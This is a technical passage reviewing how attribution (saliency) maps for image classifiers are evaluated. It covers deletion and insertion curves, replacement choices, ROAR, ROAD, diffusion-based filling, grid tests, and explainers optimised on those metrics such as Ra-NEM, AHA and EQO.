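To see how much this matters for deep networks, Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They used 11 replacements: two kinds of noise, several single colours, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image with part of its frequency content scrambled. The methods' deletion ranking on more than 2,000 photographs changed greatly from one replacement to another. It was just as unstable on a vision transformer. Someone could probably make a particular method rank first by choosing the replacement that favours it.

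The insertion rankings looked much more stable on the ResNet50, though less so on the transformer. Picard and colleagues explain this stability by the images that insertion uses. They measured how unnatural each image was to the network by comparing the network's internal features for that image with those for the nearest training image. On average, insertion accumulated 80% of its score on out-of-distribution images, whereas deletion accumulated most of its score on images that were still fairly natural. Insertion starts from an out-of-distribution image whatever the replacement, so the methods that do best are those that most quickly restore something the network recognises. The rankings may therefore agree because they all measure how the network responds to out-of-distribution images rather than how faithful the attributions are.

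Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information while keeping the image natural. They measured the first by how far the network's logits fell, and the second by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the existing replacements did well on both. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. The ResNet50 confidently assigned a class even to most images made entirely of replacement content. A deletion curve can therefore end, and an insertion curve can start, with evidence for a class that was never in the photograph.

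They propose computing a separate replacement for each network. The method describes an image as a sum of waves and fixes the strength of each wave at its average over the dataset. It then shifts the waves until the network's second-to-last layer produces values as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\left( \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}) \right) \right\|_2^2.$$

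Here $r$ contains the strengths of the waves, $\varphi$ contains their shifts, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer. The result looks like a textured pattern and differs greatly between networks. It removed information better than existing replacements that kept the image about as natural as it did.

This does better on the two measures that Picard and colleagues chose, but part of the gain follows from the construction. If the internal features are near zero, their distance to the nearest training image can't be much larger than the size of that image's own features. A good trade-off also doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct. Each network gets its own replacement, which makes scores even harder to compare between networks. Other researchers retrain the network on altered images or fill the gaps with generated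 content.

Combining the curves by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as one proposal does, doesn't solve the problem either. Picard and colleagues tested this with 10 replacements and 12 methods and found the rankings as unstable as before. They suspect that the rankings looked stable in earlier tests because those tests included no replacements that removed much information. Achtibat and colleagues used a score of this kind to compare variants of relevance propagation, so their rankings may also depend on the replacement.

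Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did not find such instability in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, which compares ten methods on four architectures using their own measures that also remove the most salient pixels. They replaced those pixels with black by default, but also tried blur, noise and other replacements, and report that the trends stayed the same. Different methods, replacements and measures could explain the different outcome. It is therefore worth checking each comparison for instability, which only requires repeating the measurement with a second replacement.

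### Breast scans with four replacements

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how a replacement can hide real differences between methods. Its network reads a breast MRI scan as a stack of slices and classifies it as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The researchers tested seven attribution methods and included rankings in random order as a control. They replaced patches in four ways:

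- Black and white masking fill the patch with values far outside the range of any scan in the test set.
- Minimum-intensity replacement fills the patch with the darkest value in the same scan.
- Attention masking leaves the pixels alone and blocks the patch inside the transformer's attention layers, so that it plays no part in the computation.

The deletion AUCs below are for methods that explain a chosen class, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Low is good.

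| Ranking | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 (0.348–0.363) | 0.409 (0.383–0.435) | 0.476 (0.438–0.514) | 0.512 (0.479–0.546) |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 (0.346–0.358) | 0.373 (0.358–0.389) | 0.377 (0.362–0.391) | 0.412 (0.394–0.430) |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 (0.340–0.353) | 0.342 (0.327–0.357) | 0.327 (0.311–0.342) | 0.336 (0.318–0.355) |
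| Grad-CAM | 0.347 (0.338–0.356) | 0.332 (0.314–0.350) | 0.323 (0.304–0.342) | 0.336 (0.314–0.358) |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 (0.351–0.366) | 0.383 (0.362–0.403) | 0.388 (0.366–0.410) | 0.417 (0.390–0.444) |

With black patches, every method's interval overlaps the random order's, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all four methods in the table are clearly better than random. The researchers think that black patches are so unlike real scans that they disrupt the network wherever they are. This explanation fits the scores, because with black patches even the random order scores 0.355, close to the 0.33 that a network would average over three classes if it gave the same answer to every scan.

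A fifth method, GMAR, scored about the same as Grad-SAM with the first three replacements. For attention masking, the study gives two different values for GMAR, 0.412 and 0.445, so its distance from random is less certain.

The researchers conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but the evidence for this is weak for the two best methods. Gradient attention rollout is ahead of Grad-CAM by 0.001 with black patches and behind by 0.010 with white ones, and these gaps are far smaller than the intervals. Comparing the two methods scan by scan might separate them. There is better evidence that the replacement determines whether the test can detect any difference from random.

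Attention masking works only for transformers, and greater separation doesn't by itself prove that a test is right. The network was also a weak classifier, with 57% accuracy on 116 test scans. An attribution can be faithful to a poor classifier, as the researchers point out, but the ranking of methods might differ for a better one.

### What to report with a score

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to its assumptions, and that studies should report those assumptions. The same is true of the scores that test attributions. A deletion AUC of 0.35 means very little unless the study also reports the replacement, the step size, the target class, the score of a random ranking and a confidence interval.

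The purpose of an explanation sometimes helps in choosing the replacement. American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* discusses a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. The official guidance describes two other comparisons, one with the average of all applicants and one with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Changing the comparison can change which reason comes first, just as moving from 0 to 0.4 did in the linear model, but a rejected applicant can at least understand the comparison. Researchers have no comparable guide for deciding whether to replace part of a photograph with black, grey or noise, so the safest course is to report results for several replacements.

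The step size matters because features removed in the same step disappear together, so their order within the step doesn't affect the score. If a single step removed the whole image, every ranking would get the same score. Step sizes vary across published tests. Samek and colleagues removed 0.157% of the image per step and stopped at 15.7%, the breast study used steps of 5%, and Elisha and colleagues went from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%. The stopping point can also matter. With attention masking on the breast scans, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied at 0.336 over the full curve. Over the first 30%, gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead, with 0.110 against 0.117, although the intervals overlap.

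A report should also name the class whose score the test follows, and say whether that score is a logit or a probability. When the breast study averaged its methods' maps over all three classes, Grad-CAM's deletion AUC rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and its interval overlapped that of the random ranking. Comparing a class-specific map with one averaged over classes therefore partly measures which method was given the class. The averaged versions also ignored the signs of the gradients, which may account for some of the increase.

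Elisha and colleagues point out that ordinary deletion tracks the probability of only one class, whereas people often want to know why the network predicted "sports car" and not "convertible". Removing the wheels might lower both probabilities, which would look like a success even though it doesn't explain why the network favored one class over the other. One of their measures instead tracks the difference between the two probabilities as the salient pixels disappear.

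A random ranking shows how much the replacement alone affects the AUC. Grad-SAM's result is stronger with attention masking, where it scores 0.412 against 0.512 for the random ranking, than with black patches, where it scores 0.352 against 0.355. Without the random scores, the lower AUC would make the black-patch result look better. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) also included an edge detector in its comparison, which is a useful second control for photographs.

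A confidence interval shows how precisely the test has measured an average over many images, but the ranking of methods can still change from one image to the next. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 if the rankings agree no more than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value for any version of the tests was 0.48. The method with the best average may therefore be a poor choice for a particular image, and someone who has to rely on one map needs to run the test on that image.

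## Retraining, realistic filling and images with a known answer

If a network's output falls after a test removes pixels, the test may have removed evidence for the class, or it may have made the image too unlike the training images for the network to work properly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the second effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had an accuracy of 76.68% on intact images and 0.5% on the damaged ones. The same architecture reached 63.53% when trained on damaged photographs, so most of the evidence was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

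### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built a test around this result and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training images.
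4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images. Low is good, because it means that the removed pixels held information that the new network could not find elsewhere.

The test covered 18 variants of attribution methods on photographs of objects, birds and food, with a random ranking and an edge detector as controls. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking at any level of removal, and they fell further behind as more pixels were removed. They also did no better than the edge detector. All three had appeared to work when the model was not retrained.

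Averaging the maps over 15 noisy copies of the image, a technique called SmoothGrad, didn't help. But two variants, which average the squares of the scores or take their variance, beat the random ranking by a wide margin on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why, but they noticed that these tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image.

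The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets, half of them for a reversed test that keeps the highest-scored pixels, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. The reversed test barely separated the methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that ROAR needed too many training runs for ImageNet, and uses the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 instead. Integrated Gradients did poorly there too, despite the axioms it satisfies.

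### A different network

*EvalAttAI* (2023) objects that retraining changes the model, so the test no longer evaluates the attribution on the network it was meant to explain. For the horse classifier that relied on a source tag, a faithful map would highlight the tag, and ROAR would then remove it from every picture. The retrained network would learn to recognise horses by their shape, so its accuracy would hardly fall and the faithful map would get a bad score.

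Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have held the same information. A good ROAR score is therefore stronger evidence that a map is faithful than a bad score is that it is unfaithful, and the poor results for Integrated Gradients do not prove that its maps are unfaithful.

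ROAR measures what information the data contain, which is not always what the network uses. Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration with artificial data can be read as evidence of this. Only four of its 16 features contain information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. A fixed linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that retraining evaluates this ranking correctly. But replacing a feature can change a linear model's output only if the feature has a non-zero weight, so the fixed model must have been using the uninformative features. All 16 features share a source of random noise, and the model can use the 12 to subtract it from the other four. In a smaller version, suppose $x_1$ is signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone. The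 model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly, so a faithful attribution has to give $x_2$ a score, although $x_2$ on its own contains no information about the label.

### What the shape of the removed area gives away

A retrained network can also learn from the removal itself. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR paints over the object. The retrained network can then answer correctly just by finding the painted area, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a poor score.

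One experiment tested how much a real mask reveals by training a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, which show where pixels were removed but contain no pixel values. With masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

They describe the leak with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling. Then

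$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask adds once the filled image is known. If the filling is a flat colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and all the information in the shape counts toward the left side. If the filling hides the mask, the last two terms nearly cancel.

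The shape can also make a map look better than it is. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on bird photographs with two rankings that ignore the network. One removed random scattered pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy after retraining:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
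|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a whole missing bird. This gives an advantage to methods that mark solid areas for removal, which may explain some of the success of the two SmoothGrad variants.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from a range of methods before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although some of the differences were small. This result is weaker evidence against the test than the rectangle is. If each score in a map is the right value plus random noise, averaging neighbouring scores can bring the ranking closer to the truth without adding information. That explanation doesn't apply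 to the rectangle, because it never contained any information about the network.

### Filling gaps from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the gaps so that the mask is hard to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

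If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves all the equations together. It then adds a little noise, because a network could recognise the filled pixels if they were exact averages.

The test should rank methods similarly whether it removes the highest-scored or the lowest-scored pixels first. On CIFAR-10, with flat-colour filling and retraining, the rank correlation between the two removal orders was −0.01, and a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked best in one order and worst in the other. The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61.

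The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 for removing the highest-scored pixels first and 0.94 for the reverse order. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from ROAR's 65 minutes to 33 seconds on the same hardware. Without retraining, the test again used the network that the maps were supposed to explain.

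ROAD assumes that filling a gap with an average of its surroundings removes the evidence. This is doubtful for small gaps, because adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89 and the filling often nearly restores the original pixels. If a map's high scores are scattered, replacing those pixels therefore removes very little information, however faithful the map is. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. The agreement between the two removal orders is encouraging, but it could also come from a shared bias.

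### Filling gaps with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a natural-looking image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a test called FUD. The test keeps the highest-scored pixels, replaces the others with noise and uses the diffusion model to turn that noise into content that fits the kept pixels. It repeats this while keeping fewer and fewer pixels, and records the network's confidence in the original class, where higher is better.

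A good generator creates a problem of its own. If the test keeps a dog's body and removes its head, the generator may paint a new head, and the network's confidence will stay high because of evidence that the test has just added. FUD therefore steers the generator away from the class. At each step the image $x_t$ moves in the direction

$$\nabla \log P(x_t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x_t),$$

after which the software restores the kept pixels exactly. The first part makes the image more natural. The other part lowers the tested network's own probability for the class $y$. FUD switches it on only for the last 5% of the steps, since the network's gradients mean little while the image is still mostly noise.

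Zhu and colleagues checked how natural the images were by measuring how well a detector could tell them from real photographs. A score of 0.5 means that the detector did no better than guessing, and 1 that it was always right. For a ResNet-50, it scored 0.90 on the images from ordinary insertion and deletion tests, 0.71 on ROAD's and 0.69 on FUD's. For a vision transformer, the scores were 0.88, 0.76 and 0.65. FUD's diffusion was therefore clearly better than black pixels, but on the ResNet-50 it was hardly better than ROAD's averaging of neighbouring pixels.

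The verdicts differ greatly from earlier ones. These are the ranks of five of the 11 methods that Zhu and colleagues compared:

| Method | FUD | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Local Attribution | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Iterative Search Attribution | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Across all 11 methods, the rank correlation between FUD and insertion is about −0.02, and between FUD and deletion about 0.23. The near-zero correlation with insertion is surprising because both tests keep the highest-scored pixels and differ mainly in what surrounds them. Some of the same researchers had developed Local Attribution and Iterative Search Attribution, and the test does not favour those methods. The comparison includes no random ranking or confidence intervals, and the methods ranked fifth to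 ninth all score between 0.268 and 0.283.

FUD adds the assumption that steering away from a class only prevents new evidence from appearing. Adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail, also push an image against the network's gradient. The filled area could therefore lower the network's confidence by itself, even if the kept pixels are the right ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They test only images that keep the important features, partly because steering would amplify adversarial effects in images that keep only unimportant ones. With the 100 diffusion steps they used, FUD takes about 4 seconds per image, so comparing 11 methods on 1,000 images takes about 12 hours.

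### Changing every pixel by the smallest possible amount

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) deliberately use an adversarial attack instead of removing pixels. Each colour value in a digital photograph is a whole number from 0 to 255. Their test raises or lowers every value by 1, whichever should reduce the network's confidence in the correct class more according to the gradient. People can't see the difference, but the network's confidence usually collapses. The test then undoes the changes, starting with the highest-scored pixels, and measures the area under the curve as confidence recovers, with a larger area indicating a better map.

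They compared 16 maps, two of them controls, on 15 combinations of dataset and network. The controls, random scores and an edge detector, should come last and second to last:

| Test | Random scores last | Edge detector second to last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Insertion, black start | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Insertion, blurred start | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Adversarial changes | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

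On average, random scores even beat Grad-CAM on deletion, with 0.302 against 0.310. The adversarial test also gave much smoother curves. Confidence rose or stayed level in 97% of its steps, while the other tests' curves moved in the expected direction in only about two thirds of their steps. SmoothGrad came first and the plain gradient second on all three datasets.

These results look less impressive once we work out which ranking the test favours. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the network's confidence at pixel value $i$, and $\varepsilon$ the size of the change. For a small change,

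$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|,$$

and undoing the change to value $i$ restores about $\varepsilon |g_i|$. The best ranking is therefore close to the order of the gradients' sizes, whatever the network is. It's no surprise that gradient methods win, or that the curve rises steadily, since every term in the sum is positive. Edge detectors and random scores come last because they don't contain the gradient. This doesn't make the test useless, but it answers the gradient's own question, which is how the output reacts to tiny changes. On the flat part of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the attack would change nothing, although the input determines the whole output. The test skips images on which the attack fails, so it would leave such a case out.

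It is also debatable whether the images are still normal. Their colours are, but no camera produces a pattern computed to defeat a network, and Zhu and colleagues place such images at the edge of the training distribution. Nieradzik and colleagues mention another limit, which applies to saliency maps in general. If a network chooses a class because some object is absent, there are no pixels to highlight or attack.

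### Grids with disconnected cells

All these tests rely on a guess about what the right answer would look like. Rao and colleagues instead changed the network so that part of the answer is certain, a construction they first described in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). They arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid, pass each one through the network's convolutional layers separately, and give each its own copy of the final classifying layers. The output for the top left photograph then cannot depend on the other three, so any score outside that cell is an error. In an ordinary photograph of a dog, a score on the surrounding grass could be correct, because the network may have used the grass.

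The score for a map is the share of its positive attribution that falls in the right cell:

$$L = \frac{\text{positive attribution in the cell}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}.$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores ¼. The bottom right photograph shows the same class as the top left one, so that a method which only finds things that look like the class will highlight both.

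Grad-CAM highlights pixels in the wrong cells because it averages gradients over the whole grid to decide which internal patterns matter for the class, then highlights those patterns wherever they occur. RISE, which scores pixels using random masks, also does badly on about half the grids, because a pixel in the wrong cell gets credit whenever it shares a mask with pixels in the right one. Integrated Gradients is almost perfect, as expected from the dummy axiom.

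Rao and colleagues also tested ordinary grids, where the whole picture goes through an unmodified network. On these grids, positive scores from Integrated Gradients were almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. Blurring the maps improved them so much that they beat Grad-CAM on one network, VGG19. This suggests that the maps contained the location but were noisy, and that blurring helped by reducing the noise.

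Layer-wise relevance propagation led on the ordinary grids because it used rules that favour positive contributions. At the input, its maps located the right cell poorly when the gamma rule's $\gamma$ was 0.01 or below, but well with the usual 0.25 or with the positive-weights rule. Rao and colleagues think these rules simply carry the signs from the last layers down to the pixels and ignore negative contributions on the way. The score doesn't measure this loss because it counts only positive attribution.

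Relevance propagation also did nearly perfectly on the disconnected grids, but nothing guarantees this. Consider a network that computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

The last two terms always cancel, so $x_2$ has no influence. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ the output is 1. The positive-weights rule counts positive contributions of 1 and 3 and gives three quarters of the relevance to $x_2$, while Integrated Gradients gives it none. Rao and colleagues show that image pixels without any influence can also get high scores if someone writes the network in a suitable form.

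### From grids to ordinary photographs

Rao and colleagues call success on disconnected grids necessary but not sufficient, because the test doesn't measure how scores are distributed inside the right cell. A map that colours the whole cell evenly would get a perfect score. So would the gradient multiplied by random positive numbers, since the gradient is zero everywhere else. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether a map correctly identifies which part of the cell the network used, such as a dog's head or its collar.

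A disconnected cell has exactly zero influence, which is rare in practice. In an ordinary photograph nearly every pixel has some effect, and the hard part is measuring how much. This difference matters for Integrated Gradients, whose maps are almost perfect when the wrong cells are disconnected but almost useless, at the level of single pixels, when they are connected. Rao and colleagues also used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, whereas people often want an explanation because the network was unsure or wrong.

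Ordinary grids are closer to normal use, but the correct answer is no longer certain. In one grid, two of the four photographs showed dogs of different breeds, and the features of one dog affected the network's output for the other breed. A map that correctly highlighted both dogs would lose points.

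## Explanation methods trained to score well on the tests

If insertion and deletion curves measure faithfulness, the most faithful ranking of an image's pixels is the one with the best curves, and a computer can search for that ranking directly. Two methods from 2026, Ra-NEM and AHA, train a network to predict such rankings. EQO, first released in September 2025, instead runs a new search for each image. It gets far higher insertion scores than any established method, but its maps are misleading.

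### Ra-NEM and the top k pixels

The area under an insertion curve is the model's output averaged over all values of $k$, the number of highest-scored pixels kept. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) point out in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that improving the curve therefore means choosing better top-$k$ sets for all values of $k$ at once.

A single ranking can't always give the best set for every $k$. Suppose that keeping feature A alone gives an output of 0.5, while B or C alone gives 0.3. Keeping B and C together gives 0.9, any other pair gives 0.6, and all three give 1. A is the best single feature, but the best pair is B and C. Adding features in the order B, C, A gives a curve with an average height of 0.73, against 0.70 for A, B, C, so the ranking with the best curve puts the best single feature last. Møller and colleagues prove that this conflict disappears if each best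 set contains the next smaller best set, but acknowledge that many real models don't meet this condition.

Computing the whole average takes one forward pass per pixel, which is too many to repeat throughout training, so Ra-NEM samples a few values of $k$ instead. If the output lies between 0 and 1, about 185 random values are enough to put the estimate within 0.1 of the true area at least 95% of the time, according to a bound in the paper. Training uses only six per image, one from each sixth of the range, because errors on single images average out over many images. The final score on a ResNet50 was 0.520 with one value per image, 0.607 with six, and 0.617 with eight.

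Another obstacle is that choosing the top $k$ pixels is a yes-or-no decision. A slight change in a score usually leaves the choice as it was, so the gradient is zero and training can't improve the scores. Ra-NEM adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to all the scores before choosing. This is equivalent to drawing $k$ pixels one after another without replacement, where the chance that pixel $i$ comes first is

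$$p_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

for scores $a$. Pixels with similar scores swap places from one step to the next, so training tries both orders. In the backward pass, the software treats the choice as a smooth function of how far each score lies above or below the $k$-th highest, and this function has a usable gradient.

The scores come from a small masking network attached to the target model, whose weights stay fixed. The masking network takes the target's internal values for an image as its input. Møller and colleagues trained it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. They measured faithfulness as insertion AUC, starting from a blurred image, minus deletion AUC with black pixels. High is good:

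| Target model | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 |
| Average | 0.494 | 0.422 | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM had the best average of the nine methods compared, but it came fifth on VGG16. It came first on three networks, though its leads over the runners-up on two of them, RISE on the ResNet50 and Integrated Gradients on the transformer, did not reach the paper's strict significance level.

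Ra-NEM can still lose to other methods on the test it was trained on, because it optimises the curves only during training. For a new image, it predicts a ranking without checking the result. In two of its worst cases on VGG16, the map swapped foreground and background. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, describe such misleading predictions as a general problem of amortised explainers. They propose detecting explanations that are likely to be poor and using extra computation on those.

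The scores don't seem to depend on training with the same replacements the test uses. A version for ConvNeXt trained only with random noise, which neither curve uses, scored 0.465, while the standard version scored 0.468.

### AHA and smooth sorting

AHA, short for Amortized Hybrid Attribution, is the image explainer that Schinagl and colleagues released in April 2026. It optimises insertion and deletion together and replaces sorting with a smooth approximation. Each rank $j$ has a target value $p_j$, and the software measures how well score $a_i$ fits that rank by

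$$L_{ij} = -(a_i - p_j)^2.$$

It then computes weights $\exp(L_{ij}/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls the smoothness, and rescales them until the weights for each region and for each rank add up to 1. During training it also adds Gumbel noise to $L$.

For example, two regions might have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, with target values of 1 and 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1. Without noise, the first region gets 82% of first place and the second gets 18%, so a mask for the top region keeps 82% of the first region and 18% of the second. If the scores were 0.76 and 0.74, the shares would be about 52% and 48%. The shares change smoothly with the scores, so the gradient can pass through them.

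Schinagl and colleagues warn that optimising individual pixels would let the explainer exploit fine artefacts that trigger weaknesses in the target model's architecture. They therefore rank the cells of a grid during training, vary the grid's size and position at random, and penalise isolated high scores. The trained explainer still scores every pixel.

They tested AHA on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and averaged the results over black, grey and blurred replacements:

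| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.527 |

TIS removes different subsets of the transformer's patches and measures the output. Without refinement, AHA scored better than TIS on deletion but not on insertion. Each refinement step adjusts the explainer's weights to improve the deletion and insertion curves for the one image being explained. After three steps, AHA scored better than TIS on both measures.

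### EQO and its record insertion score

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, put no such restraints on the basic version of EQO, or Ensemble Quantile Optimization. For each image it optimises five masks, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. Every mask lies inside the next larger one, and the final map is their average. The only goals are a high output for the class and the right amount of image in each mask. These are the AUCs for a ResNet50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs:

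| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.424 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.355 |
| Plain gradient | 0.257 | 0.125 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.089 |
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.642 |

Integrated Gradients has the best ImageNet deletion scores in the comparison and the worst insertion scores, on both ResNet50 and VGG16. The pixels it ranks highest tend to be scattered, which could explain both results. Replacing scattered pixels may quickly make a photograph unrecognisable to the network, whichever pixels they are, and many scattered pixels may have to be restored to a plain background before anything is recognisable. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, which would have helped to test this explanation. Integrated Gradients has an insertion score of 0.089 here and 0.397 in the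 Ra-NEM study, possibly because that study started insertion from a blurred photograph.

EQO has the worst deletion score in the comparison, which could have been a warning. But subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as the Ra-NEM and AHA studies do, still puts EQO first by a wide margin.

An insertion AUC of 0.849 shows that EQO's highest-scored pixels control the output, but not that they do so through the same computation the network used on the original photograph. The network may have recognised a dog in the photograph using units that respond to snouts and ears, but classified fragments of it on a plain background as "dog" using units that respond to some odd texture. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting.

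A saliency map is supposed to show what the network did with the original image. The network may have several routes to the same output, just as either "superb" or "moving" was enough for a positive film review, but a route that becomes important only after the test has altered the image shows only what the network can do.

### Switching off the original channels

To detect rerouting, Zhang and McMillan look at the channels in the network's last block before the classifying layers. A channel is a group of units that look for the same pattern at different positions. VGG16 has 512 of them in this block and ResNet50 has 2,048. The procedure has three steps:

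1. Run the original photograph and set to zero the channel whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class most.
2. Repeat this with the remaining channels until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less.
3. Keep all the selected channels at zero and measure the insertion curve again.

The result is the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion AUC without the selected channels}}{\text{insertion AUC with all channels}}.$$

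A high ratio means the score hardly depends on the channels that supported the original prediction. On the ResNet50, unconstrained EQO kept 82% of its insertion score, while the other methods in the main comparison kept between 38% and 46%. Integrated Gradients kept 34%, but Zhang and McMillan list it separately because its insertion score is so low. On VGG16, EQO kept 79%. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG16 left every method's score almost unchanged, so it matters which channels are removed. EQO also had the highest ratio at all three layers and all three stopping points tested on VGG16.

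However, the ratio may overstate the rerouting because it uses probabilities. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a photograph a 95% probability of "dog", which corresponds to a gap of about 2.9 between the two logits. If removing channels reduces this gap by 3, the probability roughly halves. For an optimised image with a gap of 8, the same reduction lowers the probability only from 99.97% to about 99.3%. EQO maximises the logit directly, so part of its high ratio could come from a larger starting gap.

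Zhang and McMillan also compared the units' values in the last block for the altered images with those for the original photograph. On the ResNet50, the mean squared difference was 1.49 for EQO, 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and 0.50 for Grad-CAM. By cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the values, Integrated Gradients was further from the original than EQO (0.49 against 0.59). A large departure from the original values doesn't show rerouting by itself, because the Integrated Gradients images also depart from them and mostly fail to bring back the prediction.

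### Finding a class in a black image

In the other diagnostic, Zhang and McMillan replace the photograph with an entirely black image and use EQO to explain a class, such as "goldfish". They then apply the finished mask and check whether the network's top class is now "goldfish". They repeat this for each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network doesn't already assign to the black image.

Given a black image containing no objects, unconstrained EQO still found patterns that the network classified as the requested class, for between 92.8% and 100% of the classes on six networks. It could do this because the replacement in this test isn't black, so a mask that mixes it with the black image can form a pattern. The test shows that the method can create evidence, but it doesn't measure how much of the map for a given photograph comes from created evidence.

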